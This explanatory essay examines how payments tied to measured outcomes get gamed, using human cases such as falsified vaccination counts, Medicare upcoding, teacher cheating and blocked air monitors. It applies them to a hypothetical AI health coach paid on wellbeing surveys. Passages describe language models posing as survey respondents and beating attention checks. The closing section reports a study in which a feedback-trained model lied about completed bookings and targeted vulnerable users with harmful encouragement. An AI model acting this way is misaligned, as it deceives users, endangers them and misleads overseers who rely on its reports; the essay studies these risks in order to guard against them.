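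Before the November 2026 US elections, Polymarket also announced a system for monitoring its traders that combines automatic alerts with human investigators (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Adds Election Trading Checks Ahead of Nov. 3 Midterms*, 2026). Suspicious bets can reveal a problem that is not visible in the measurement. In Paris, the doubled betting and improbable wins drew attention to the thermometer. A wellbeing contract has no bettors, so someone who falsified its score would leave no trail of trades.

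## What happened when people were paid for measured health, learning or clean air?

Governments and aid organisations have paid or judged people by measured vaccinations, illness, test scores, waiting times and air pollution. Researchers and auditors checked the official figures against a second source, such as a household survey or a repeat exam. These checks are the most direct evidence on paying for human welfare, although the programmes rewarded people, companies and governments, not AI agents.

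People often use "gaming" for three different responses: falsifying records, shifting effort away from whatever the contract leaves out, and choosing whom to serve or count. As an example of the third, the health coach's operator might sign up people at a low point who would probably recover anyway, and drop those who were getting worse. Every answer could be true even if the coach had helped nobody. An auditor who checks records against reality will catch only the false records.

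### Vaccinations that surveys could not find

In the early 2000s GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child they reported as immunised. An infant counted as immunised after three doses of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Governments compiled the totals from clinic records, so they supplied the counts that determined their own payments.

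Household surveys provide a second count, because interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask about the children's vaccinations. Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, used surveys to check the official figures from 51 countries that received the payments. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional immunised children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). About 53 per cent of the reported improvement was therefore real (41 to 66 per cent across that range). GAVI had paid $290 million, or $39 for each additional immunised child in the survey estimate.

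The overstatement varied widely between countries. According to the University of Washington's press release about the study, *global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), 39 of the 51 governments overstated the increase in coverage, six of them about fourfold. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100 per cent, but in surveys it was nearer 50.

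It is less clear how much of this was cheating. Eight governments under-reported their increase and lost money as a result, so honest error must explain part of the mismatch. Stephen Lim said the researchers did not know the exact cause, and suggested poor record-keeping in clinics or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets. A blog post from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, added that the surveys also contain errors.

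Large gaps between reported and surveyed immunization coverage also occur without a payment per child. GAVI had ended the scheme by 2014 (McQueston, 2014, *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*). Pond, Bekele and colleagues (2021) report in *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* that data from Ethiopia's clinics have implied coverage above 95 per cent since 2015, while surveys found 53 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2019.

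Still, poor statistics alone do not explain the timing. Lim and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in a given year, and still found that GAVI's payments widened the gap. Sandefur and Glassman conclude in *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2014) that governments misreported to donors under schemes like this one. They also describe governments that were themselves misled. When schools began to receive a grant for each pupil instead of charging fees, official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates. So the person who inflates a figure may work several levels below whoever signed the contract. An honest operator of the health coach could unknowingly pass on false answers from a subcontractor.

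GAVI lost $140 million through inaccurate vaccine reporting, and the loss was the same whether or not anyone lied. It froze the reward payments after a study revealed the misreporting, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008).

The 7.4 million children really were vaccinated, but some of them would have been vaccinated without the scheme. To estimate the effect of GAVI's support, Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, compared changes in 51 eligible countries with changes in 37 somewhat richer countries that were not eligible. They found that support raised coverage with this vaccine by 12 percentage points, or about 8 when they used only survey data. They also found that it reduced deaths before the age of five, which GAVI did not pay for, by about 12 per 1,000 births. Their estimates cover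 all of GAVI's support, including the vaccines, so they don't isolate the effect of the $20 payments. An earlier study of only the countries near the income limit for eligibility found little or no effect for most vaccines.

### Patients who look sicker on paper

Medicare Advantage lets private insurers run Medicare coverage for older Americans. The government pays an insurer a yearly amount for each member, multiplied by a risk score that rises with the number and seriousness of the member's diagnoses. Without this kind of adjustment, insurers would have a strong reason to avoid sick people. But the insurers submit the diagnoses, so each extra one can bring them more money. In traditional Medicare, most payments to doctors do not depend on how many diagnoses they record.

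An insurer's members may have high risk scores because the insurer exaggerates how sick they are or because they really are sicker. To separate the two explanations, the economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton studied counties where the share of people in private plans had changed, in a paper published in 2020. Switching insurance does not make a county's population sicker, so its average risk score should have stayed the same, but it rose as private plans grew. From the size of the rise, they calculated that private plans gave people risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than traditional Medicare would have given them.

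*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that private plans will cost the government $76 billion, or 14 per cent, more in 2026 than traditional Medicare would for the same people. The table shows how MedPAC calculates the difference.

| Source of the difference | Effect on 2026 spending |
|---|---|
| Favourable selection | +$57 billion |
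| More intensive recording of diagnoses | +$22 billion |
| Everything else | −$3 billion |
| Total | +$76 billion |

Favourable selection means that private plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. If someone with a diagnosis hardly ever sees a doctor, for example, a private insurer receives the standard amount for that diagnosis and spends little. MedPAC estimates that favourable selection costs more than twice as much as the extra diagnoses, and it requires no false records. People's own habits may lead them to choose private plans without insurers arranging it, but the design of a plan's benefits can also put off people who need expensive care.

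MedPAC expects risk scores in private plans to be about 10 per cent too high in 2026. Medicare corrects for the extra diagnoses by cutting every plan's scores by 5.9 per cent, which leaves them about 4 per cent too high. The cut is uniform, but insurers inflate their scores by very different amounts. In 2024, 16 per cent of members were in plans whose scores were inflated by less than the cut, so the correction penalised those plans. Eight insurers had scores more than 20 per cent above the level in traditional Medicare. Differences in how much people manipulate cause the same difficulty in Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulable data.

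The size of the problem is in dispute. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026) describes a recent report in which the Congressional Budget Office estimates that federal spending on a person rises by roughly 15 per cent when that person switches to a private plan. The office also attributes about 4 per cent of extra cost to recorded diagnoses. Buck's *MedPAC* (2026), a memo from a group that promotes Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis in which CMS's leaders put the difference in recorded diagnoses at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. The group has an interest in a low figure, but CMS pays Medicare's bills, so its leaders' analysis deserves some weight.

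None of these estimates measures fraud. MedPAC says that private plans submit some fraudulent diagnoses and also record real ones more thoroughly, and that available data often cannot separate the two. For example, a plan may correctly list a patient's mild kidney disease when a doctor in traditional Medicare had no reason to write it down. Insurers also search patients' old charts for diagnoses that doctors did not submit. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* reports that a new rule excluding such diagnoses when they are not linked to a visit should lower average payments by 1.5 per cent.

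Auditors can look for false records more directly by reading medical files. Becker's reports in *Humana received $10.5M in Medicare Advantage overpayments, OIG audit finds* that federal auditors examined 240 cases from a Humana plan in Louisiana, and the files did not support the diagnosis in 218 of them (91 per cent). The auditors chose only diagnoses known to be error-prone, such as acute stroke, so the rate for all diagnoses is probably much lower. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* that audits of two other plans found overpayments of almost $180 million over two years.

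For the health coach, the equivalent of a risk score would be an adjustment for how troubled its users were at the start. The adjustment seems fair because it stops the operator from avoiding people with serious problems, but it would also let the operator earn more by describing its users as more troubled than they are.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began to attach serious consequences to a standardised test. Schools with low reading scores went on probation and could be forced to reorganise, and pupils in some grades needed a minimum score to move up. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched for teachers and administrators who had raised the scores by cheating, using the answers that every pupil in grades 3 to 8 gave to every question between 1993 and 2000.

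Their method combines two kinds of evidence. If a teacher corrects the answer sheets, the class makes a large gain that disappears the next year, because the pupils never learned the material. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by their average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. If r₁ is a class's rank this year and r₂ is the rank of the same pupils' gain the next year, the class receives a score of

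r₁² + (1 − r₂)².

A class that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.05 scores 1.81. Pupils with an excellent teacher keep what they have learned, so their class might rank at 0.95 and then at 0.50, which gives a score of 1.15.

The other evidence comes from the answers. A teacher in a hurry tends to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves blocks of identical answers or a class that gets hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

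Suspicious gains and suspicious answers can each arise by chance, but they rarely occur together in honest classrooms. Suppose 10 per cent of 5,000 classes have suspicious gains and 10 per cent have suspicious answers. If the two were unrelated, about 50 classes would have both. If 250 classes have both, cheating probably accounts for around 200 of them. Jacob and Levitt's working paper (2002) reports about 200 cheating classrooms a year in the real data, or 4 to 5 per cent of the total.

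Jacob and Levitt regard this as a minimum. When they altered answer sheets to test their method, it missed many moderate cases, and it would hardly ever detect a teacher who gave pupils extra time. Retests in spring 2002 strongly confirmed the cases it did flag. *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that the school district retested more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions. Scores fell sharply in the flagged classrooms, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains.

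After 1996, cheating rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils, where the new rules mattered most. It did not rise in average or high-achieving classes. It was also less common where it took more work, such as in mixed-grade classrooms whose pupils sat two different exams at once. Teachers evidently responded to the effort and reward involved, much as the model of the health coach assumes, though most apparently did not cheat at all.

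Cheating explains little of the overall rise in scores. An early version of the study found cheating in about 2 per cent of classrooms and attributed no more than 10 per cent of the gains to it, according to The Chicago Reporter. Cheating was about twice as common in the later estimate, so the 10 per cent figure may be too low.

The other 90 per cent was not necessarily learning of the kind parents wanted. In a separate 2005 study of the same policy, Jacob found that reading and mathematics scores rose sharply on the test that counted, but younger pupils showed no matching rise on a state exam with no consequences attached. The gains seem to have come largely from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder on the day. Schools had also shifted effort away from science and social studies and placed more pupils in special education, whose scores the official calculation left out.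 Chicago's schools thus responded in all three ways, and altering answer sheets was probably the smallest part of their response.

### Shorter waits in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government rated England's health service organisations each year from zero to three stars, based largely on whether they met waiting-time targets. Little money depended directly on the ratings, but the chief executive of a hospital with no stars risked dismissal. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined this system in a 2006 paper, *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

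Some organisations changed their records. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some services' response times bunched just below that limit. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. Earlier, the National Audit Office had found that nine hospital trusts improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients. A few cases looked deliberate, while in others junior staff had followed incorrect procedures.

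Diverting effort from unmeasured work could do more harm than falsifying records. Bristol Eye Hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital's waiting times for new patients could have passed any audit, because those patients did see a doctor sooner.

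The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. The hospitals supplied these figures themselves, and Bevan and Hood point out that nobody audited them systematically enough to say how much of the improvement was genuine.

Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the same harsh regime. The economist Carol Propper and colleagues compared the two countries and found that waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. They found no general sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or sent patients home in worse health. This suggests that Bristol was not typical, although a national average can improve while one clinic does serious damage.

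### Blocked air monitors in Xi'an

In the 2000s, Chinese cities counted their "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was 100 or below. The count affected environmental awards for cities and the evaluation of their officials. A day with a reading of 101 did not count, so a city could gain as much credit by slightly underreporting pollution on a borderline day as by reducing it.

Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang looked for manipulation in cities' daily air pollution reports from 2001 to 2010. In honest data, readings just below the limit should be about as common as readings just above it. In about half of the cities, they found a suspicious break at the limit in the particulate readings. Their test shows where the reports look wrong, but not how much the cities understated pollution.

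Choosing which measurements to count could also make the air look cleaner, even when the instruments were accurate. Steven Andrews, an environmental consultant, showed in 2008 that part of Beijing's reported improvement in air quality came from the city no longer counting some monitoring stations near heavy traffic and adding others in cleaner areas.

China later automated its monitors so that readings went straight to the national government, which made it harder for local officials to change the numbers. In early 2016, staff of a district environmental bureau in Xi'an repeatedly entered a monitoring station and blocked its air intake with cotton yarn, which filtered out part of the pollution. The station then correctly measured and transmitted the pollution level of the filtered air. The national monitoring centre noticed that the readings were unusually low, and a court jailed several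 of the officials in 2017.

Satellite-based estimates from the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index suggest that, despite the falsification, particulate pollution in China fell by about 40 per cent between 2013 and 2020, when the government was judging officials by much stricter pollution targets. The local officials who reported to Beijing could not tamper with the satellites, but the measurements do not show how much of the fall came from pressure on officials and how much from other changes, such as new limits on coal burning.

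Sharp limits, like 100 on an index or eight minutes for an ambulance, let anyone who narrowly misses them qualify with a small falsification. Medicare's ACCESS programme has the same weakness, because a clinic whose patient's blood pressure has fallen by 9 of the required 10 mmHg needs only one reading that is 1 mmHg too low. The health coach's contract pays in proportion to the rise, so a small lie earns only a little extra.

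### What paying clinics achieved in Rwanda

Rwanda provides some of the best evidence that paying for results can help people. In 2006 its government began to pay clinics for each service they delivered to mothers and children, with an adjustment for quality. In a 2011 paper in *The Lancet*, Paulin Basinga and colleagues compared 80 clinics that joined the scheme early with 86 that joined about two years later.

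Clinics in a payment scheme usually receive more money than others, and extra money may improve care by itself. To remove this effect, the government raised the comparison clinics' budgets by the average amount the scheme paid. Basinga and colleagues also surveyed households about the care they had received, so a clinic could not improve the study's results by inflating its records.

Births in clinics rose by 23 per cent relative to the comparison group. Preventive visits rose by 56 per cent for children under two and by 132 per cent for children aged two to four. The number of women who completed four prenatal visits did not improve, and neither did the number of children who received all their vaccinations.

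The effects were largest for services that paid well and required little work from the staff. A birth at the clinic earned about $4.60, while a woman's completion of four prenatal visits earned less than 40 cents and depended on her coming back. Multitask theory predicts this pattern. Even an honest clinic will favor the services that pay more for less effort, so a payer who sets the prices badly will get real services in the wrong mix.

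A clinic could in principle have increased visits without improving health by summoning children for useless appointments, so Paul Gertler and Christel Vermeersch studied the children's growth in the same experiment. They found that babies under one were heavier for their age by about half a standard deviation, a large effect, and that children aged two to four were taller for theirs. The scheme did not pay for weight or height, so clinics had nothing to gain by falsifying either, and the researchers took the measurements themselves.

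Rwanda's scheme also paid for events that an outsider could confirm. For example, a visitor could ask a mother whether she gave birth at the clinic. The health coach's contract instead pays for a change in how satisfied people feel. A visitor who asked the coach's users the same question again might only hear the answer that the coach had encouraged.

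## Is wellbeing harder to measure securely than a price?

Attackers have falsified many prices, but in a busy market other people make money by correcting a false price through arbitrage. Survey scores don't have this protection.

Suppose bitcoin trades at $60,000 on most exchanges, but someone's purchases push it up to $66,000 on one of them. Traders can buy bitcoin elsewhere for $60,000, sell it on that exchange for $66,000 and keep the difference, less fees. The profit is enough to attract them, so nobody has to organise them or tell them that something is wrong. Each sale pushes the price back down, so the manipulator has to keep buying from everyone who sells to hold it at $66,000. If traders sell 1,000 bitcoins at that price, the manipulator overpays by $6 million.

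Suppose a survey puts the average life satisfaction of the health coach's users at 6.4 when the true average is 6.0. Someone who knows this cannot buy life satisfaction at 6.0 and sell it at 6.4. A betting market on the score would not help either, because it would pay out on the published figure. A trader who expected the operator to inflate the score would profit by betting on a high one. Traders would have a reason to estimate the true average only if the bets settled on a second, more trustworthy measurement, and then the contract might as well use that measurement itself.

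Arbitrage did not protect Tectonic, whose token hardly anybody traded, and it could not correct the false figures supplied at Bonzo and Ostium. Even then, anyone could have looked up the true price elsewhere.

| Question | Price in a deep market | Wellbeing score |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone profit by correcting an error? | Yes, through arbitrage | No |
| Does changing the number cost money? | A lot by trading, but little extra by forging the report | Little by altering records; changing people's answers takes effort, which software can spread over many users |
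| How fast does it move? | Within seconds | For the average of many people, over weeks or months |
| Can somebody check it later? | Yes, exchanges keep records of trades | Only in part, because people asked later report how they feel now or what they remember |
| Does a fact settle disputes? | Yes, the trades | No, only what each person reports |
| Does it matter why the number changed? | Seldom, since a loan is as safe as its collateral is valuable | Yes, since the payer wants to pay only for what the agent caused |

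### Answers that change when life does not

A user who has just had an argument may answer 5 instead of 6. One person may give a 7 to a life that another would give a 9. Somebody who expected a promotion may be disappointed with a year that would once have pleased them. A large survey averages out such influences if they vary at random, but sometimes they shift everyone's answers in the same direction. The economist Angus Deaton found that asking Americans about politics first lowered their ratings of their own lives by more than the worst of the 2008 financial crisis did.

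Medicare's survey of hospital patients shows similar effects. In 2016 CMS randomly assigned patients from 51 hospitals to different survey methods, as it describes in *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (2017). People who answered by telephone tended to give more positive ratings, and people who answered late gave less positive ones. Patients who were in worse health or had more education also rated their care lower. CMS adjusts hospitals' scores for the survey method and the mix of patients. The health coach's contract has no such adjustment, so an operator that switched from text messages to phone calls halfway through might be paid for a rise in scores that the switch itself caused, perhaps without intending to.

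CMS's figures also show how little of each answer concerns the organisation being judged. After the adjustments, differences between hospitals accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in patients' answers about how often their pain was well controlled. Averaging many answers makes the differences visible. With 300 completed surveys for each hospital, the share of the variation in hospital averages that reflects lasting differences between hospitals is

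300 × 0.008 / (1 + 299 × 0.008) ≈ 0.71,

which CMS classes as adequate. Yet if the hospitals' averages follow a bell curve, a hospital in the middle of the rankings that raised all its patients' answers by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of individual answers) would overtake about two thirds of the hospitals above it. A nudge too small to notice in any one patient can therefore decide who gets paid.

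### Influence on the person who answers

Car dealers have for years dealt with payments that depend on customers' ratings. According to Edmunds' *Why car salespeople beg for top customer survey scores*, a salesperson's pay, and possibly their job, may depend on perfect 10s, and dealerships with better scores are more likely to get the most popular cars. A dealer quoted in WardsAuto's *Dealers Unhappy With Satisfaction Surveys* described rewards for customers who gave high marks. He also said staff at some dealerships recorded wrong addresses for unhappy buyers so that the survey never reached them.

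It is unclear how well coaching works. In a J.D. Power study of 97,000 car buyers (F&I and Showroom, 2004), only 6 per cent said anyone had tried to influence their answers, and those buyers gave substantially lower scores. Pressure may annoy people, or dealers may put more of it on customers who are already unhappy. Buyers may also not report the most successful coaching, because someone who happily gives a friendly salesperson a 10 may not feel influenced.

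In health care, the payer also has to worry about what the provider does to the patient. Medicare's hospital survey asked patients how often staff had controlled their pain well and had done everything they could to help with it. From 2012, the answers affected hospitals' payments. Doctors complained that this pressured them to overprescribe opioids, which are addictive. CMS removed the pain scores from the payment formula starting in the 2018 financial year, but said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect", as Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* reports.

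University of Michigan researchers then studied more than 31,000 surgical patients at 47 hospitals and found no link between the amount of opioids prescribed and the hospitals' pain scores, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores*. But they counted the drugs that patients obtained in the 30 days after leaving hospital, while the survey asked about pain during the stay. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, an interview study, several clinicians named payment tied to patients' ratings as one influence on inappropriate opioid use. These accounts are evidence only of what the clinicians believed, but doctors who wrongly believe that more opioids will raise the score may still prescribe them and harm patients.

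CMS proposed new questions about how often staff had talked with patients about their pain and its treatment. These questions are safer to ask because a hospital can improve its scores without prescribing anything, but they measure conversation instead of pain relief, which was the result CMS wanted.

The coach's influence on its users is harder to judge, because users may need to change how they see their lives. Suppose a user stops caring about a promotion and rates their life a point higher. Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse after reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. The user may have learned what matters to them, or the coach may have talked them out of a reasonable ambition because it is paid more when they are content. The survey answer is the same in both cases. Developers who train language models on users' approval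 face a similar problem.

### Respondents who do not exist

An operator can also raise the score by inventing users instead of influencing real ones. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether an AI system could pass as a survey respondent. Westwood built a program that gave a language model an invented person's age, income, education and home state, and stored its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent.

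Westwood gave 300 invented respondents 20 standard attention checks, which survey companies use to catch careless people and simple bots. They failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. When told to type 17 if they were human and the digits of pi if they were a language model, they always typed 17. They also declined 97.7 per cent of the tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

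Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers could have changed which candidate led in national polls of about 1,600 people from the last week of the 2024 US presidential race. That number is small partly because the race was close.

The health coach would be an easier target. If 100 of its 1,000 users were fake and answered 6 at the start and 10 at the end, the average would rise by 0.4. At five cents an answer, 26 weekly answers from each fake user would cost $130 in total, and the contract would pay $20,000.

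To save time, Westwood's program generated most of the answers directly, without the slower software that entered them on a survey website. The 99.8 per cent pass rate therefore measures how plausible the answers were, but not whether fake respondents could get and keep accounts with a survey company.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected in a panel, because companies such as Prolific follow the same respondents over time and look for coordinated activity. Westwood published the code that generates answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse. The reply's complaint that Westwood withheld the code is therefore only partly correct, but outsiders would need those scripts to test the stronger claim. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's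 authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Their argument gives the health coach's payer little reassurance, because the operator recruits its own users. It doesn't have to fool a survey company into accepting invented people unless the payer insists on using one.

Researchers disagree about how often AI agents already answer surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study funded by Prolific, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. It detected agents in 11 to 16 per cent of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1 per cent or less everywhere else. Even the flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a pilot, Prolific's detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of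 the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders check the detector.

Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests and platforms, and researchers could not see who was at the keyboard in either. Both concern surveys that pay each respondent very little, so a low rate of fakes in them is weak evidence about the rate under a contract where a few hundred fakes could earn thousands of dollars.

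Better detectors may help for a while. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that the accuracy of existing text detectors fell towards chance when agents imitated a whole person, though combining clues from the agents' behaviour improved detection. They warn that an agent's instructions can remove individual clues. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents often said they were AI and refused surveys meant for people, but a dishonest operator would choose agents that did neither.

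### What proof of personhood can stop

Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a real and distinct person. World ID issues a credential after scanning a person's iris. The survey company CloudResearch asks for a government identity document and a matching selfie. It concedes that stolen identities or compromised accounts could get around this, but says that doing so at scale would be much harder.

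Such checks make it difficult to invent hundreds of users, but they do less to stop real people from having an agent or another person answer for them. New Instruments' *Who Answered This Survey?* distinguishes made-up respondents from a real respondent who lets an agent fill in the survey and collects the payment. Westwood points out that an identity check at the start doesn't guarantee that a human finishes the survey, and that it raises privacy concerns when the questions are sensitive. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker identities.

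In the health coach example, proof of personhood would raise the cost of a fake answer from five cents to the price of renting somebody's identity. If 100 rented identities earn the operator $20,000, renting them is profitable at any price below $200 each. Cheating would therefore be much more expensive, but it could still be profitable. The check also wouldn't stop the coach from flattering real users into giving higher answers.

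### Would the rise have happened anyway?

Even an accurate score can lead to the wrong payment. Suppose wellbeing rises by 0.4 points among the coach's users, but also rises by 0.3 among similar people without a coach over the same months, perhaps because winter has ended. The coach has added 0.1 points, worth $5,000, but the contract pays $20,000. No instrument can directly measure the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the coach.

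In 2013 Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to lend $7 million for preschool places for children from low-income areas around Salt Lake City, Utah. The deal was a social impact bond, in which private investors pay for a service and the government repays them if the service meets agreed targets. *Investing in Our Future*, by Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, explains that repayments depended on a vocabulary test children took when they entered preschool. Those with very low scores formed a "high-risk" group. For every year from kindergarten to sixth grade in which a child in this group did not need special education, investors received 95 per cent of the extra funding that the state would have given for a special-education pupil. That funding was $2,607 a year for the first cohort.

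In the first results, only one of 110 high-risk children needed special education in kindergarten, and Goldman Sachs received $260,000, as Spencer (2018) reports in *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don't*. The payment rule in effect credited the preschool for every high-risk child who did not need special education. Ellen Peisner-Feinberg, who studies early education, called it "kind of ridiculous" to assume that all of the children would have gone into special education, according to The Chicago Reporter. Nine experts who reviewed the programme for *The New York Times* also found problems with how it measured success, as K-12 Dive reports.

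If 30 of the 110 children would have needed special education without preschool, the programme prevented 29 placements, and investors were also paid for preventing 80 that would never have happened. Nobody knows the real number, but there are reasons to think the contract set it too high. Only about 3 per cent of children nationally score as low on the vocabulary test as the high-risk group, while 19 per cent of the Utah children did. Pupils in the main school district spoke nearly 200 languages at home, so some may have scored badly because they were still learning English. The organisers also removed children from the group if an assessment during preschool found that they needed special education, so the results left out some of the most likely failures.

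Dubno and colleagues, who include the programme's evaluator and an officer of the charity that managed it, defend the choice of group. They cite a study in which 74 per cent of children with similarly low language scores at age three later needed special education. But 34 per cent of the higher-scoring children in that study needed it too, so special education may have been more common there.

They also compared the high-risk group with all low-income children in Utah and found fewer placements up to second grade and a similar rate from third to sixth grade. Since children with such low scores would normally do worse than average, the preschool may well have helped them, but the comparison cannot show by how much. The investors still reached the maximum return for the second and third groups of children before the payment period ended.

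The bond was well protected against falsification. Only the evaluator knew which children were in the high-risk group, so teachers could not withhold a referral to help the investors. The state's education board supplied the placement records. The overpayment, if there was one, came from the contract. Utah could not build a proper comparison group in 2013 because its records did not show which children had missed preschool.

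A later bond in Chicago used a control group of children from similar backgrounds who had not attended preschool. Families that choose preschool may still differ from those that don't, so researchers prefer to assign places at random. A comparison group also adds a second number that someone could profit from manipulating. The health coach's operator would earn as much from a false fall of 0.4 points in the comparison group as from a false rise of the same size among its own users.

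### Where a wellbeing score is safer

One advantage of a wellbeing score over a price is that it has an upper limit. If the average starts at 6.0, manipulation can raise it by at most 4 points, which would cost the payer $200,000 for 1,000 users. Bonzo's contract had no such limit and accepted a price about a trillion times too high.

Average satisfaction also changes slowly, so if the average for 1,000 people jumped by a full point in a week, that would be a warning. A wellbeing contract can withhold the money while somebody investigates. A crypto lending service has to accept large jumps because tokens sometimes double in a day, and waiting months for each price would expose it to a crash. An operator could still avoid suspicion by inflating the satisfaction score a little at a time.

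The score combines many people's answers, so an operator trying to raise it by bribery would have to get 400 of its 1,000 users to add a point each, and any of them might report it. If the software only puts users in a good mood before they are asked the question, they have no bribe to report.

The most useful advantage is that a payer can measure wellbeing by surprise. Suppose an outside firm picks 400 users at random, on a date the operator doesn't know, confirms in person that they exist, and interviews them. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the firm's average will usually be within 0.2 points of the true one, whether the coach has 1,000 users or 10 million. At $20 an interview, the survey costs $8,000, which is a lot to spend protecting a $20,000 payment but almost nothing for a $200 million one.

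Westwood thinks that polls which draw their samples from lists of addresses are probably immune to AI respondents, because a fake person cannot volunteer for them. A contract that paid for the wellbeing of a whole town could use such a sample. If the operator could not predict whom the surveyors would visit, it would have to influence the whole town to manipulate the result. That is hard for people but may be easy for software that already talks to everyone there.

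## Do AI agents tamper with the measures they are judged by?

The teachers who altered answer sheets and the officials who blocked air monitors stood to gain from better test scores and air readings. An AI model has no salary or career, so it is less obvious why paying its operator would make it cheat. The payment would have to affect the model's training, its instructions or the operator's choice of model.

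During training, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This training reward can shape behaviour even if the model has no information that a score exists. A prompt can give a trained model a goal, and the model then plans how to achieve it. A payment goes to the operator and does not by itself change the model.

The health coach's operator could pass its incentive on to the coach by training it on conversations that came before high survey scores, or by instructing it to raise the average score to 6.4. Nearly all the experiments involve training rewards or prompted goals, so they are good evidence about a coach whose operator does this but weak evidence if the operator simply collects the money.

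### Training a model on its users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to the health coach. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in nearly all the tests. The model talked with users simulated by language models, who gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more users, and repeated the process.

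The experiments covered four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel booking, advice about risky actions, and politics. Harmful behaviour grew within a few rounds in all of them. In the travel task, the booking tool failed and users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking or to talk the user out of travelling. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

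At first, every simulated therapy user rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users easy to influence. Even when 2 per cent of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Two per cent of the health coach's users would be 20 people. Raising all their scores from 6 to 10 would raise the average by only 0.08 and earn the operator $4,000, so a small group of easily influenced users cannot produce a large false gain. But the coach could harm those 20 people badly without anyone noticing. A reviewer who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have more than a one in three chance of missing all 20.

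The researchers tried to fix the problem, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training to each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. In the booking task, using a second model to discard harmful-looking conversations before training stopped the lies about completed bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

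When a trained model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by citing the user's wellbeing. An operator who checked the health coach's stated reasons might therefore find only reasons that cite the user's wellbeing.

The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The models are also far weaker than those of 2026.

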